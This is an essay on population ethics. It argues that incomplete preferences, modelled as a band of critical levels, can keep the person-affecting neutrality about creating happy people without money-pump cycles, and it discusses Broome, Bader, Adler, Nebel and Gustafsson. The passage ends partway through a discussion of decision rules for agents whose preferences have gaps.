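# Incomplete Preferences as a Stable Form of the Person-Affecting Restriction

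## Two readings of "adding happy people is neutral"

The person-affecting restriction is a principle in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. Its slogan is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, states it in two clauses. The first, the restriction proper, is that if outcome A is better than outcome B, then A is better than B for at least one individual. The second, a dominance condition, is that if A is better than B for someone and worse for no one, then A is better than B. Arrhenius adds the second clause because people on both sides of the debate seem to accept it, but it causes much of the trouble for the restriction.

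The restriction is fairly tame so long as a choice affects only how well a fixed group of people fare. Things get harder when the choice settles who exists. Suppose Peter lives in one outcome and never lives in another. Is the first outcome better for Peter? The philosopher John Broome has an argument, which Arrhenius quotes, that it cannot be. If living were better for Peter than never living, then never living would have been worse for him; but in that case there would have been no Peter for it to be worse for. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, labels the conclusion Existence Anticomparativism: existing can't be better for a person than not existing. Add the restriction, and creating a happy person cannot make an outcome better unless somebody else gains. (Arrhenius also considers an escape from Broome's argument: a guardian angel who cared only about Peter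 would choose a happy life for him over no life, and one could define "better for Peter" that way. The restriction then stops supporting neutrality.)

Jan Narveson gave the intuition its best-known form in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, had already pointed out that unborn people are not a special kind of people. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the thought "the intuition of neutrality" and shows how much ordinary judgement depends on it. Safer roads save some people from an early death, those people have children, and the total wellbeing of their descendants is generally far greater than their own. Economists who put a value on road safety leave the descendants out, and Broome can explain this only by the belief that adding people is neutral. He shares the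 intuition but ends up rejecting it.

There is also an intuition against neutrality, since future good lives could contain everything that makes present lives worth having, including joy, knowledge and love. Thornley thinks these initial intuitions cancel out. The slogan is still disputed, and Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *It's Good To Create Happy People* that if it is false, preventing human extinction becomes far more important. Almost nobody extends the neutrality to miserable lives. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the usual view that there is strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would foreseeably be worth living. The lives discussed below are all good.

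### Three worlds and a money pump

Three possible worlds differ only in whether a person called Alice ever lives and, if she does, how well her life goes. Everyone else exists in all three and is equally well off in each.

- World 1: Alice never exists.
- World 2: Alice exists, with lifetime welfare 10.
- World 3: Alice exists, with lifetime welfare 12.

The obvious reading of "neutral" is "exactly as good". Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls this the Principle of Equal Existence and, following Broome, describes it as all but self-contradictory. On this reading, World 2, which adds Alice to World 1 at 10, is exactly as good as World 1, and so is World 3, which adds her at 12. Since both are exactly as good as World 1, Worlds 2 and 3 must be equally good. But World 3 is better, since it is better for Alice and the same for everyone else.

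One can keep the equality by limiting it to a single level of welfare. If the neutral level is 10, World 2 is as good as World 1, and World 3 is better than both. This view is consistent, but it gives up the claim that adding happy people is neutral, because creating Alice at 12 would be an improvement. Broome takes the intuition to cover a range of levels, from somewhere above a bad life up to a very good one, or perhaps with no upper limit.

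The practical counterpart of this contradiction is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own lights even though its preferences allow each trade. Shah (2022) built one from worlds like these in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Assume the agent thinks two more units of welfare for Alice are worth more than a dollar.

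| Trade | Move | Payment | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | World 1 to World 2 | receives $0.01 | +$0.01 |
| 2 | World 2 to World 3 | pays $1.00 | −$0.99 |
| 3 | World 3 to World 1 | receives $0.01 | −$0.98 |

The agent ends in World 1, where it started, but 98 cents poorer. The one-cent payments matter because an agent that rates two worlds as exactly equal has no reason to move between them, but an extra cent is enough to make it prefer one. So the agent strictly prefers World 2 with a gain of one cent to World 1 with no gain or loss. It prefers World 3 with a loss of 99 cents to World 2 with a gain of one cent, and World 1 with a loss of 98 cents to World 3 with a loss of 99 cents. But it also prefers World 1 with no gain or loss to World 1 with a loss of 98 cents, so its preferences form a cycle.

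Weakening the neutrality doesn't necessarily help. Shah considers a "moderate" view that gives the creation of a happy life a tenth of its full weight. With Alice's numbers, someone with this view would move from World 1 to World 2 without compensation. They would then give up as much as 2 units of value to reach World 3, because Alice is now going to exist and her gain counts in full. They would return to World 1 for anything over 1.2 units, a tenth of 12. If they give up 1.9 units and receive 1.3, they lose 0.6 units overall.

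An agent might avoid the money pump by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Greaves, in *Week 3*, a set of Oxford seminar notes, records the reply "Not if they see it coming" to the claim that money pumps exploit people with cyclic preferences. Shah says he has in mind an agent that judges each trade without regard to later ones, and he grants that a rule for choosing a whole policy at once can avoid the loss. Such a rule does seem to avoid the loss, but it doesn't save the Principle of Equal Existence, which contradicts the ranking of World 3 over World 2 whether or not anyone offers a trade.

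### What a trade between populations is

Moving from World 3 "back" to World 1 means not creating Alice, rather than getting rid of her once she exists. Population ethicists compare timeless outcomes, each of which, Greaves notes, covers the whole history of the universe, past and future. Broome's timeless population includes Julius Caesar and everyone yet to be born, so killing a person does not remove her from it. By "subtracting" a person, he means not bringing into existence someone who would otherwise have existed.

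So the trades are revisions of a plan, and they all take place before Alice exists. Someone first plans for no Alice, then for Alice at 10, then for Alice at 12, then for no Alice again, and only the last version of the plan comes about. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, use a similar set-up, in which a social planner ranks far-future populations while none of the people in them has yet been born or conceived. (They assume that the planner can compare populations of different sizes, which is the very thing in question here.)

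Once Alice is born, World 1 is no longer available. A commenter on Shah's post, MichaelStJules, observed that trade 3 would then mean either killing Alice or moving to an impossible world in which she was never born. Killing her produces a fourth history, in which she dies early with a lifetime welfare of, say, 4. That history contains the same people as World 3 but is worse for Alice. If nobody else gains from her death, the restriction ranks it below World 3, even though it is neutral about whether she ever lives. Her loss of 8 units is also what Broome means by the harm of death, which is the difference between the overall goodness of her life if she continues to live and its goodness if she dies.

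Reading worlds as whole histories also deals with another commenter's proposed repair, on which creating a happy person is neutral but moving from a happy person to no person is bad. Shah agrees that such a view can be stated in a way that avoids money pumps, but objects that its verdicts depend on what one takes as the default. On this view, averting extinction is enormously valuable if described as preventing a move from many happy people to none, but neutral if described as a move from none to many. If the view ranks complete histories, how World 1 compares with World 3 doesn't depend on which is the current plan.

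Elliott Thornley, replying to Shah, listed four families of person-affecting theory that can avoid the circle, and the trade at which each can stop. Presentism counts only people who exist now, so a presentist won't pay a dollar for the not-yet-existing Alice and refuses trade 2. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever one chooses. Alice is not one of them, so a necessitarian also refuses trade 2. Actualism counts everyone who actually exists at some time. An actualist may refuse trade 3, because if she does, Alice will be actual and her welfare will matter. Harm minimization measures harm by how far a person's welfare falls short of what it could have been. When World 3 is available, Alice suffers a shortfall of 2 in World 2 and none in World 1, where she doesn't exist, so a harm minimizer refuses trade 1. These theories also face objections. MichaelStJules pointed out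 that a presentist who has made trade 1 will make trade 2 if it is offered after Alice is born. Greaves objects that presentism ranks a blissful future and a hellish one as equal if everyone in them is yet to be born, that actualism lets the ranking of two outcomes depend on which of them comes about, and that under necessitarianism and harm minimization a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, treats dependence on a person's "temporal or modal status" as the distinguishing feature of person-affecting views in general.

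### Indifference and incomparability

The other reading of the slogan doesn't depend on time or on which options are available. It starts from a gap in the argument against equal existence. Broome defines neutrality as the claim that a world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the world without her. It doesn't follow that the two are equally good. Broome illustrates this with Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needed him and escaping to Britain to fight with the Free French. Plausibly, neither option was better than the other, nor were they equally good.

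We can tell the two situations apart by taking two options, neither of which seems better, and slightly improving one. If they were equally good, the improved option must now be better than the other, because it is better than its original version, which was exactly as good as the other. Suppose the crossing to Britain became a little safer. If the student had been indifferent, he should now sail. If he is still torn, he was not indifferent, and his options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. An agent whose preferences show the same pattern has a preferential gap.

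The test applies to Alice's worlds because World 3 is World 2 with a small improvement. If World 2 were exactly as good as World 1, World 3 would be better than World 1, which contradicts the slogan. A person who holds that creating Alice is neutral at both 10 and 12 therefore has a gap between her existence and her non-existence, rather than being indifferent.

A ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, and incomplete otherwise. It is cyclic if a chain of steps, each to an option at least as good as the last and at least one to a better option, leads back to its starting point. The equal reading of the three worlds is complete and cyclic, because World 2 is as good as World 1, World 3 is better than World 2, and World 1 is as good as World 3. On the incomparable reading, World 3 is still better than World 2, but neither can be ranked against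 World 1, so the ranking is incomplete and has no cycle. Greaves notes that "equally good" is transitive and "incomparable" clearly is not, so the argument that refuted equal existence does not work against incomparability.

Shah's payments do not restore the cycle, provided the gap is wide enough that gaining or losing a cent doesn't close it. World 2 with an extra cent is then no better than World 1 without it, and World 1 with a loss of 98 cents is no better than World 3 with a loss of 99 cents. The agent therefore has no preference for making trade 1 or trade 3. It has no preference against them either, so it could still make all three trades and lose 98 cents. Whether a sensible rule of choice prevents this is a separate question about money pumps that exploit gaps.

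Not everyone accepts that the small-improvement test detects incomparability. Gustafsson (2013) argues that some of the comparisons it relies on may be indeterminate, and Broome himself thinks that in supposed cases of incomparable value, it is actually vague which option is better. The meaning of "incomparable" also varies. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses the common assumption that items are incomparable whenever none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such items "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for items that stand in no positive value relation at all, which leaves room for a fourth relation. The wider sense is enough for Alice's worlds, because the cycle is broken by the absence of the three familiar relations alone.

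A more serious difficulty comes from the dominance clause in Arrhenius's statement of the restriction, which lets the money pump work even if existence and non-existence are incomparable for Alice. In trade 1, somebody gains a cent and nobody is worse off, including Alice, because World 2 is not worse for her than World 1. By the second clause, World 2 with the cent is therefore better. The same reasoning applies to trade 3. Arrhenius has a version without money, to which Greaves attaches numbers. In outcome A, x lives at 10 and y at 5; in B, y lives at 10 and z at 5; in C, z lives at 10 and x at 5. Each pair of outcomes has one person in common. B is better than A for y, C is better than B for z, and A is better than C for x, while nobody else is better or worse off in any of these comparisons, so the dominance clause ranks the three outcomes in a cycle.

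Getting gaps between whole outcomes therefore requires weakening the clause so that A is better than B if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else, but the two are incomparable overall if they are incomparable for anyone. That removes both cycles. Arrhenius rejects this reply because of what else it leaves unranked. In one outcome, a vast number of people suffer horribly. In another, the same people all have excellent lives, and one additional person exists, also with an excellent life. Under the weakened clause, the second outcome is not better than the first, because the additional person makes them incomparable. Arrhenius finds this "hardly believable", and it is hard to disagree. The example is a reason not to let one additional person create a gap that no benefit to the others can close, and the formal theories of incomparable populations differ over how wide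 they make the gaps.

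## The case for leaving different populations unranked

The philosopher Ralf Bader defends gaps as wide as the one Arrhenius finds hardly believable. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, he holds that two outcomes with different numbers of people are always incomparable, however well or badly those people fare. He reaches this view by asking what total utilitarianism adds up. The theory ranks outcomes by total welfare, but this could be a sum of what is good for each person (personal good) or of what each life contributes to the goodness of the world (impersonal good).

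Bader thinks the impersonal sum gives the wrong reason for caring about happiness. An impersonal utilitarian wants Alice to be happy because the world then contains more of something valuable, and Alice is only a container for it. Derek Parfit compared such views to looking for the greatest mass of milk, which might be found in a heap of bottles with one drop in each. Critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up, gives a reason to use fewer bottles, but milk is still all that matters. Other utilitarians recognise personal good and then convert it into impersonal good, which Bader likens to seeing that a painting is beautiful but appreciating it for its price.

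Bader objects that giving moral weight to both personal and impersonal good counts some benefits twice. Giving an existing person ten more units of welfare is good for her and good for the world, whereas creating Alice with ten units is good only for the world, if existing is not better for her than never existing. He adds that the two kinds of good have no common unit in which to trade them off. He therefore drops impersonal good altogether, so facts about which outcome is better have to consist entirely of facts about what is better for people.

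When one person gains and another loses, there is no single person from whose point of view the gain outweighs the loss. Bader thinks we can still rank such outcomes by taking up the point of view of several people together, without supposing that the world has a point of view of its own. He also thinks that personal good allows impartiality, by which he means indifference to who occupies which position. He applies this to merely possible people, so on his view an outcome in which only Beth lives, at wellbeing level 12, is better than one in which only Ann lives, at level 10. But if existence can't be better for a person than non-existence, the first outcome is better for neither woman. Bader therefore gives up the restriction as Arrhenius states it in favour of what Parfit calls a "wide" version.

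When two populations differ in size, however, comparing them requires comparing somebody's life with no life. Bader gives two reasons why this is impossible. First, "better for Alice" relates two lives, and if she exists in only one of the populations, there is only one life. Second, how good a life is depends on what it is like, but a life that nobody lives isn't like anything. This leaves a ranking on which D is at least as good as E if and only if they contain the same number of people and the total welfare in D is at least as great as in E.

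A natural reply is that a happy life is good for Alice, even if not better for her than the alternative, and that this is reason enough to create it. Bader responds that goodness counts in favour of an option only by exceeding the goodness of the alternative, which requires a comparison. Much of his argument depends on this claim. A total utilitarian could accept that there is no comparison for Alice and still say that a life that is good for her makes the world better. Bader would call that view impersonal, but it is less obvious that it treats Alice as a container.

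### A band of critical levels

Another route to gaps begins with the critical-level utilitarianism that Bader dismisses. As Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, recount, Broome objected that any single critical level would be hard to identify and justify, and the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson responded in 1992 by replacing the level with an interval. In a general form, the theory takes a set S of critical levels and ranks outcomes u and v as follows:

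u is at least as good as v if and only if Σ[f(uᵢ) − c] ≥ Σ[f(vⱼ) − c] for every c in S.

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the lifetime welfare levels of the people in u and v, and f is an increasing function. If f flattens out as welfare rises, it gives extra weight to the worse off. In the examples below f(w) = w, so f drops out. If the two outcomes contain the same number of people, c cancels, and the outcome with more total welfare is better. If the numbers differ, u is at least as good as v only if it scores at least as high as v at every critical level in S. If u scores higher at some levels and v at others, the two are incomparable.

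If S = [0, 20], c can be any number from 0 to 20. When we compare Alice's three worlds, everyone else cancels out. World 2 exceeds World 1 by 10 − c, which is +10 when c is 0 and −10 when c is 20, so the two are incomparable. World 3 exceeds World 1 by 12 − c, which runs from +12 to −8, so they are incomparable too. But World 3 is better than World 2, because it exceeds it by 2 whatever c is. This fits the slogan and contains no cycle, because "at least as good on every level" is transitive if "at least as good" is transitive on each. The neutrality has limits. Creating Alice at 25 would make things better by at least 5 units on every level, and creating her at −5 would make things worse.

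Benefits to other people can also make World 2 better. If World 2 gives the others B more units in total than World 1, the difference is B + 10 − c, and World 2 is better once B reaches 10. So this version avoids the problem in Arrhenius's example, where one additional person kept an enormous improvement from counting as an improvement.

Let S contain all real numbers. If u has more people than v, u is worse than v for a high enough c and better for a low enough c, so no pair of outcomes with different numbers of people is ranked. With f(w) = w, this is the same ranking as Bader's, although he would not describe it as agreement among critical levels, each of which he regards as impersonal. It also makes creating a miserable life incomparable with not creating it. Someone who wants neutrality about all happy lives but not about miserable ones could choose S = [0, ∞) instead. Creating Alice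 at any positive level would then be incomparable with not creating her, and creating her at a negative level would be worse. But creating her at level 10 while giving others a benefit B would still be incomparable with doing neither, however large B is, because B + 10 − c is negative for a large enough c.

Bossert and colleagues call the set of welfare levels at which adding a person leaves the outcome incomparable with the original the critical set. They prove a version of an earlier result that this set must be an unbroken interval if it has at least two members, provided that "at least as good" is transitive and raising people's welfare always gives an outcome at least as good. Suppose that creating Alice at 10 and at 12 are both incomparable with not creating her, but creating her at 11 is at least as good as not creating her. Creating her at 12 is at least as good as creating her at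 11, so by transitivity it is at least as good as not creating her, which contradicts the supposition. If not creating her were instead at least as good as creating her at 11, it would also be at least as good as creating her at 10, which is again a contradiction. The interval must also be bounded if some life is good enough for its addition to be at least as good as its absence, and some life is bad enough for the reverse. That assumption excludes both unlimited choices of S. Bossert and colleagues require a bounded interval in their own definition.

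With S = [0, 20], creating Alice at exactly 20 counts as better than not creating her, because the difference 20 − c is zero at one level and positive at all the others. The critical set therefore lies strictly between 0 and 20, though S includes both numbers. If the formula required a positive difference at every level, creating Alice at 20 would be incomparable with not creating her. Bossert and colleagues call the version with the weak inequality critical-band utilitarianism and the strict one critical-range utilitarianism, and point out that several earlier writers took them for the same theory. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley uses "critical range" for the general idea that an additional life improves a population only if its welfare is above the range. The endpoints probably matter little in practice, but under either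 version, outcomes with different numbers of people are never exactly equally good, because equality would have to hold for every c in S and can hold for only one.

### How the gap grows with the numbers

The band from 0 to 20 is equivalent to a single critical level of 10 with a margin. After 10 is subtracted from everyone's welfare, one population ranks above another of a different size only if its total is higher by at least 10 units for each person by which their sizes differ. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, generalise this by letting the margin be any function h(k) of the difference in size, k, within limits that keep the ranking transitive. For the band, h(k) = 10k. They also study a constant margin, such as h(k) = 10 whether the populations differ by one person or a million.

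The choice between a constant and a proportional margin matters for neutrality. Adding one person at 11 yields a surplus of 1 over the critical level, which is within either margin, so the new outcome is incomparable with the original. Adding a hundred people at 11 yields a surplus of 100. The outcomes are still incomparable under the proportional margin, which is now 1,000, but the addition is an improvement under a constant margin of 10. With that constant margin, adding a hundred people at the same level is neutral only if the level is between 9.9 and 10.1. Someone who thinks that creating one happy person is neutral presumably thinks the same about creating a hundred, and so needs the margin to grow in proportion. Bossert and colleagues show that, given their other conditions, margins must be proportional if copying both populations the same number of times never changes how they compare.

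Gaps of this kind also help avoid two implications in population ethics. The repugnant conclusion is that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The sadistic conclusion is that adding miserable people can be better than adding people with good lives. With S = [0, 20], neither follows. On the level c = 20, a vast population of barely good lives counts as terrible, so it can't be better than the small, happy one. On c = 0, adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. The lower end of the band has to reach zero to avoid the sadistic conclusion. If S were [5, 20], adding one person at −1 would be better than adding a hundred people at 1, since even on the most favourable level, c = 5, the hundred would count for −400 and the one for −6.

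A weaker version of the sadistic conclusion remains. One population has a single person at −100, and another has thirteen people at 10, the level that counted as a good life for Alice. With c = 0, the thirteen score higher, 130 to −100, but with c = 20 they score lower, −130 to −120. So the one horrible life is neither better nor worse than the thirteen good ones, though most people would expect it to be worse.

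### What the gap consists of

Johan Gustafsson proposes avoiding this result by changing what counts as a good life. Besides good, bad and neutral, he recognises a fourth category of value, "undistinguished". A slight improvement makes a neutral thing good, but it may leave an undistinguished thing neither good nor bad. He pictures value as having two dimensions, goodness and undistinguishedness. One thing is better than another if it has more goodness and the two differ more in goodness than in undistinguishedness. Every life has some undistinguishedness.

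The band runs from 0 to 20 if each life has 10 units of undistinguishedness and its goodness is its welfare minus 10. World 3 is then better than World 2, because Alice has 2 more units of goodness in it and the same undistinguishedness. World 3 adds 2 units of goodness and 10 of undistinguishedness to World 1, so those two worlds are incomparable. (Multiplying these pairs by probabilities handles gambles, though theorems about gambles create further trouble for gaps.) On Gustafsson's proposal, Alice's life at 10 or 12 is undistinguished for Alice herself as well. The thirteen lives in the example above are therefore not good lives, and nobody has to say that a bad life is no worse than thirteen good ones. But this greatly weakens the slogan, which was about happy people, because neutrality now holds only for lives that are not good. Lives above the range are good for the people who live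 them, and creating them makes the outcome better.

Wlodek Rabinowicz understands neutrality as a form of incommensurability, namely parity, the fourth relation that Chang defends. On his analysis, two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. The numbers in S then represent permissible ways of weighing an additional life. One person may prefer that Alice exist at 10 and another that she not exist, without either making a mistake, but both must prefer World 3 to World 2. This account goes beyond saying that two outcomes cannot be ranked, because it specifies which preferences between them are permissible. Unlike Gustafsson, Rabinowicz allows that some lives could be neutral for the people who live them.

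Both proposals differ from Broome's view that the critical level is vague. The same formula can express his view if each number in S is treated as one way of making "better" precise. Every precise reading then has a single critical level, but there is no fact about which number it is. "World 2 is better than World 1" is true on readings that set the level below 10 and false on the others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. On the incomparability view it is false, so someone who believes that creating Alice is not an improvement is right. Vagueness also allows at most one neutral level, because every precise reading has exactly one, whereas the slogan requires many.

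### Three strengths of incomparability

Of the two proposals so far, one confines incomparability to a band and the other makes populations incomparable whenever their sizes differ. A more extreme view makes populations incomparable whenever they contain different people, even if their sizes are the same. The weakened dominance clause that blocks Arrhenius's cycle has this effect. The three views give the following verdicts, with S = [0, 20] for the band.

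| Change | Gaps within a band | Gaps whenever numbers differ | Gaps whenever identities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth at 12 exists instead of Ann at 10 | Better | Better | Incomparable |
| Alice is added at 10 | Incomparable | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Alice is added at 25 | Better | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Alice is added at −5 | Worse | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Alice is added at 10 and others gain 50 | Better | Incomparable | Incomparable |

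The comparison of Ann and Beth is a small version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so a policy that ruins the lives of people living two centuries from now may be worse for none of them, because they would not have existed under a different policy. Most people still think it would be better if the happier people existed. Nebel (2019) notes in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction* that some philosophers accept the counterintuitive implication and refuse to compare outcomes with different people. He calls this a "radical view" that one should perhaps not dismiss out of hand.

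Adler (2024) argues in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* that anyone who rejects comparisons with non-existence ends up close to this radical view. He models the ranking of outcomes as a balance of claims. A person has a claim in favour of the outcome in which she is better off, a null claim if she is equally well off in both, and an "incomparable" claim if her welfare levels can't be compared. If existence is incomparable with non-existence, Ann and Beth have only incomparable claims, even if one would have a wonderful life and the other a terrible one.

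Adler thinks the two claims could offset each other, leaving Beth's existence ahead, if the incomparability came from disagreement among several acceptable complete rankings. The band works this way. On a critical level c, Ann's existence counts for 10 − c and Beth's for 12 − c, so Beth's counts for 2 more on every level, though neither woman's existence can be ranked against her non-existence. But if Bader is right that non-existence provides no life to compare with existence, there are no acceptable rankings of the two, and so no disagreement among rankings. Adler concludes that on such a view, one outcome can be better than another only if somebody who exists in both is better or worse off, and he finds this "too counterintuitive to be believed".

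Bader would answer that he compares Beth's life directly with Ann's and never has to compare either with non-existence. Adler grants in a footnote that this might save the same-number cases, but thinks that incomparability in all different-number cases is reason enough to reject the view. Adler seems right to give these cases so much weight, because a policy that changes who is born will almost always change how many people are born. Suppose one policy leads to 1,000 people at 30 and another to 1,001 different people at 35. The band favours the second policy by 5,035 − c, at least 5,015 units. On Bader's view the policies are incomparable, because the second has one more person. So he solves the non-identity problem in the same-number version that philosophers discuss, but not in most of the cases that made people worry about it. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*,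 rejects both forms of the underlying idea, arguing that a difference in numbers is never enough by itself for incommensurability, even within some range.

Adler prefers to allow comparisons with non-existence. He follows Arrhenius, Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug, for whom "World 2 is better for Alice than World 1" means only that World 2 would be better for her if it came about. World 1 needn't be worse for her if it came about instead. This solves the non-identity problem within the restriction, because Beth's existence is better for Beth. It also ends neutrality, because creating a happy person is better for that person, and the repugnant conclusion follows if welfare is measurable. Bader observes that the conclusion looks less repugnant on this view, because the people in the huge population benefit from existing. But the restriction now supports a duty to create happy people, which someone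 may have adopted it to avoid.

### Gaps among the same people

Nebel has found a problem for the restriction that doesn't involve creating anybody and requires only that some lives be incomparable in welfare. He supposes that a great philosopher's life and a great artist's life are incomparable, and that asthma makes either life slightly worse, but not worse than the other. Cat and Dana are twins who exist whatever happens. In outcome C, Cat is a philosopher, Dana is an artist, and both have asthma. In outcome D, they have switched careers and neither has asthma.

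D seems better than C. Nebel supports this by adding an intermediate outcome in which the twins have switched careers but both still have asthma. This outcome contains the same two lives as C, and nobody in either outcome is better off than anybody else, so the two are equally good from an impartial point of view. D is better than the intermediate outcome for both twins, so by transitivity it is better than C. But D isn't better for Cat, because a healthy artist's life is incomparable with the life of a philosopher with asthma, and it isn't better for Dana for a similar reason. Therefore, one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone, even when the same people exist in both.

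A defender of the restriction could deny that lives are ever incomparable in welfare, or that "at least as good" is transitive, but Nebel thinks the least implausible reply is to reject the impartiality principle. It would then matter which twin leads which life, so C and the intermediate outcome need not be equally good. This reply suits someone who thinks that outcomes with different people are incomparable, since they already attach weight to people's identities. It is much harder for Bader to accept, since ranking Beth above Ann, as Bader does, depends on identity being irrelevant. Nebel also notes that Narveson proposed the restriction in a broadly utilitarian spirit, and that utilitarians are committed to impartiality.

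Adler's idea of offsetting claims suggests another reply, though he does not apply it to the twins. Suppose there are two acceptable comparisons of the careers, one that puts the philosopher's life at 50 and the artist's at 40, and one that reverses these numbers. Asthma lowers either life by 2 units. Moving from C to D, Cat loses 8 and Dana gains 12 on the first comparison, while Cat gains 12 and Dana loses 8 on the second. The gain exceeds the loss by 4 on both comparisons, so D is better on balance. The restriction as Arrhenius states it still fails, because D is not better for any one person on both comparisons. A looser version still holds, which requires only that on each acceptable comparison the better outcome be better for someone. This concession seems modest, but only those who explain gaps by a range of acceptable comparisons can make it.

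### What remains of neutrality

"Adding happy people is neutral" can mean that it doesn't make an outcome better, or that it makes no difference to how outcomes compare. Incomparability preserves the first claim. If S = [0, 20], the first claim holds for lives strictly between 0 and 20, and if the band has no upper limit, it holds for every happy life. Creating Alice also doesn't make the outcome worse.

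The second claim no longer holds. If Bob, who exists in all three worlds, loses 5 units in World 1, the outcome is worse. If Alice is also created at 10, the difference from the original World 1 is −5 + 10 − c, which ranges from +5 to −15, so the outcome is no longer worse. If Bob instead gains 5 units and Alice is created, the difference ranges from +15 to −5, so his gain no longer makes the outcome better. Alice's existence therefore cancels changes to Bob's welfare of less than 10 units in either direction, which Broome calls greedy neutrality. If her existence were neutral in the way that adding zero to a sum is, Bob's loss would still make the outcome worse and his gain would still make it better.

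## The case that an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation

An agent with gaps has no reason to make Shah's losing trades, but no reason to refuse them either. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that such an agent is irrational. He tries to derive completeness and the other axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational preference, from the idea that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

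His simplest set-up involves no money. An agent plans for World 3 (Alice at 12) and knows it will face two choices. In the first, it can keep World 3 or give it up. If it gives World 3 up, it then chooses between World 1 (no Alice) and World 2 (Alice at 10). Because World 1 is incomparable with the other two, the agent's preferences allow it to give up World 3 and then take World 2. Alice then lives at 10 instead of 12, nobody else is better off, and the agent considers this worse than World 3.

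Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring of an option is the same as that option except that it is worse in one respect the agent cares about. World 2, for example, is a souring of World 3. The agent knows the whole set-up in advance, but looking ahead doesn't obviously help, because the agent's preferences don't settle how it will choose between World 1 and World 2.

The pump assumes that Worlds 2 and 3 contain the same Alice. If a person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced her, an agent that gave up World 3 and then changed course might create a different woman, in which case World 2 would not be worse for Alice. Gustafsson considers this objection to a money pump built on another puzzle about populations. He replies that what is essential to a person shouldn't depend on the direction of time, and that nobody thinks a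 person could have died only in the way she actually will. This may not persuade someone who thinks that origins matter more than endings. But the pump requires only that Alice could have had a slightly different history, which seems a modest assumption because all the changes of plan take place before she is conceived.

### Losses that an agent may avoid and losses that it must accept

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and permitting if rationality allows the agent to do so. The two-step pump is not forcing, because the agent can keep World 3 or stop at World 1. Gustafsson hesitates to call it permitting, because he thinks choosing either side of a gap is neither permitted nor irrational, but he says his argument only needs the choice not to be irrational. He concedes that such a pump is a poor way to make money, since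 the exploiter may end up just swapping World 1 for World 3.

He therefore builds a longer one, the Precaution Money Pump, in which a cautious agent has to lose. In a version with Alice, the agent again starts with World 3, and Bob exists whatever happens. The exploiter makes up to four offers and stops once the agent accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of declining |
|---|---|---|
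| 1 | Alice lives at 11 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Alice lives at 10 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Alice never exists | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Alice never exists and Bob loses 1 unit | Alice lives at 12 |

If the agent declined all four offers, it would keep World 3 and lose nothing. With critical levels from 0 to 20, every outcome in the table that includes Alice is incomparable with every outcome that doesn't, even when Bob loses one unit. Gustafsson considers the worry that there may be no slightly worse version of never existing. That might be a problem for someone comparing her own existence with her non-existence, but an agent comparing whole populations can always make World 1 worse by taking something from Bob.

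The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, which it might accept or decline. Declining offer 3 might therefore lead to no Alice and a loss for Bob, which is worse than no Alice and no loss. It can't lead to anything better, because Alice at 12 is only incomparable. So a cautious agent accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between Alice at 10 and no Alice, and the agent might again accept or decline. Declining offer 1 might therefore lead to Alice at 10, which is worse than Alice at 11, and can't lead to anything better. So the agent accepts offer 1, and Alice lives at 11 when she could have lived at 12.

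This pump is forcing only if rationality requires the agent to be cautious at offers 1 and 3. Gustafsson derives this requirement from four premises, which are easier to follow in the two-step pump.

1. It is irrational to give up World 3 and then take World 2.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence of choices must include an irrational choice.
3. Taking World 2 at the second choice is not irrational, because World 3 is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer World 1 to World 2.
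4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The first three premises imply that giving up World 3 is irrational if the agent goes on to take World 2. The fourth implies that it is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at World 1. This is odd because the agent may exchange World 3 for World 1 if no further offer follows, but not if someone will then offer it World 2, which it is free to decline.

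### Four rules for choosing across a gap

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, complain that orthodox decision theory gives agents with gaps no advice. The most obvious rule is to pick any option that no other available option beats. In the two-step pump, this rule allows the agent to end up in any of the three worlds. Foresight doesn't change this if the agent has no memory. The agent can see at the start that World 3 beats World 2 and set out for World 1 instead, but by the second choice World 3 is no longer available and nothing else beats World 2, so the rule permits World 2.

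Under the veto rule, the agent leaves its current option only for one it strictly prefers. We can picture the agent as a committee of subagents, one for each critical level from 0 to 20, any of which can veto a move. At level 5, World 3 is better than World 1, so the level-5 subagent vetoes the first move and the agent keeps World 3.

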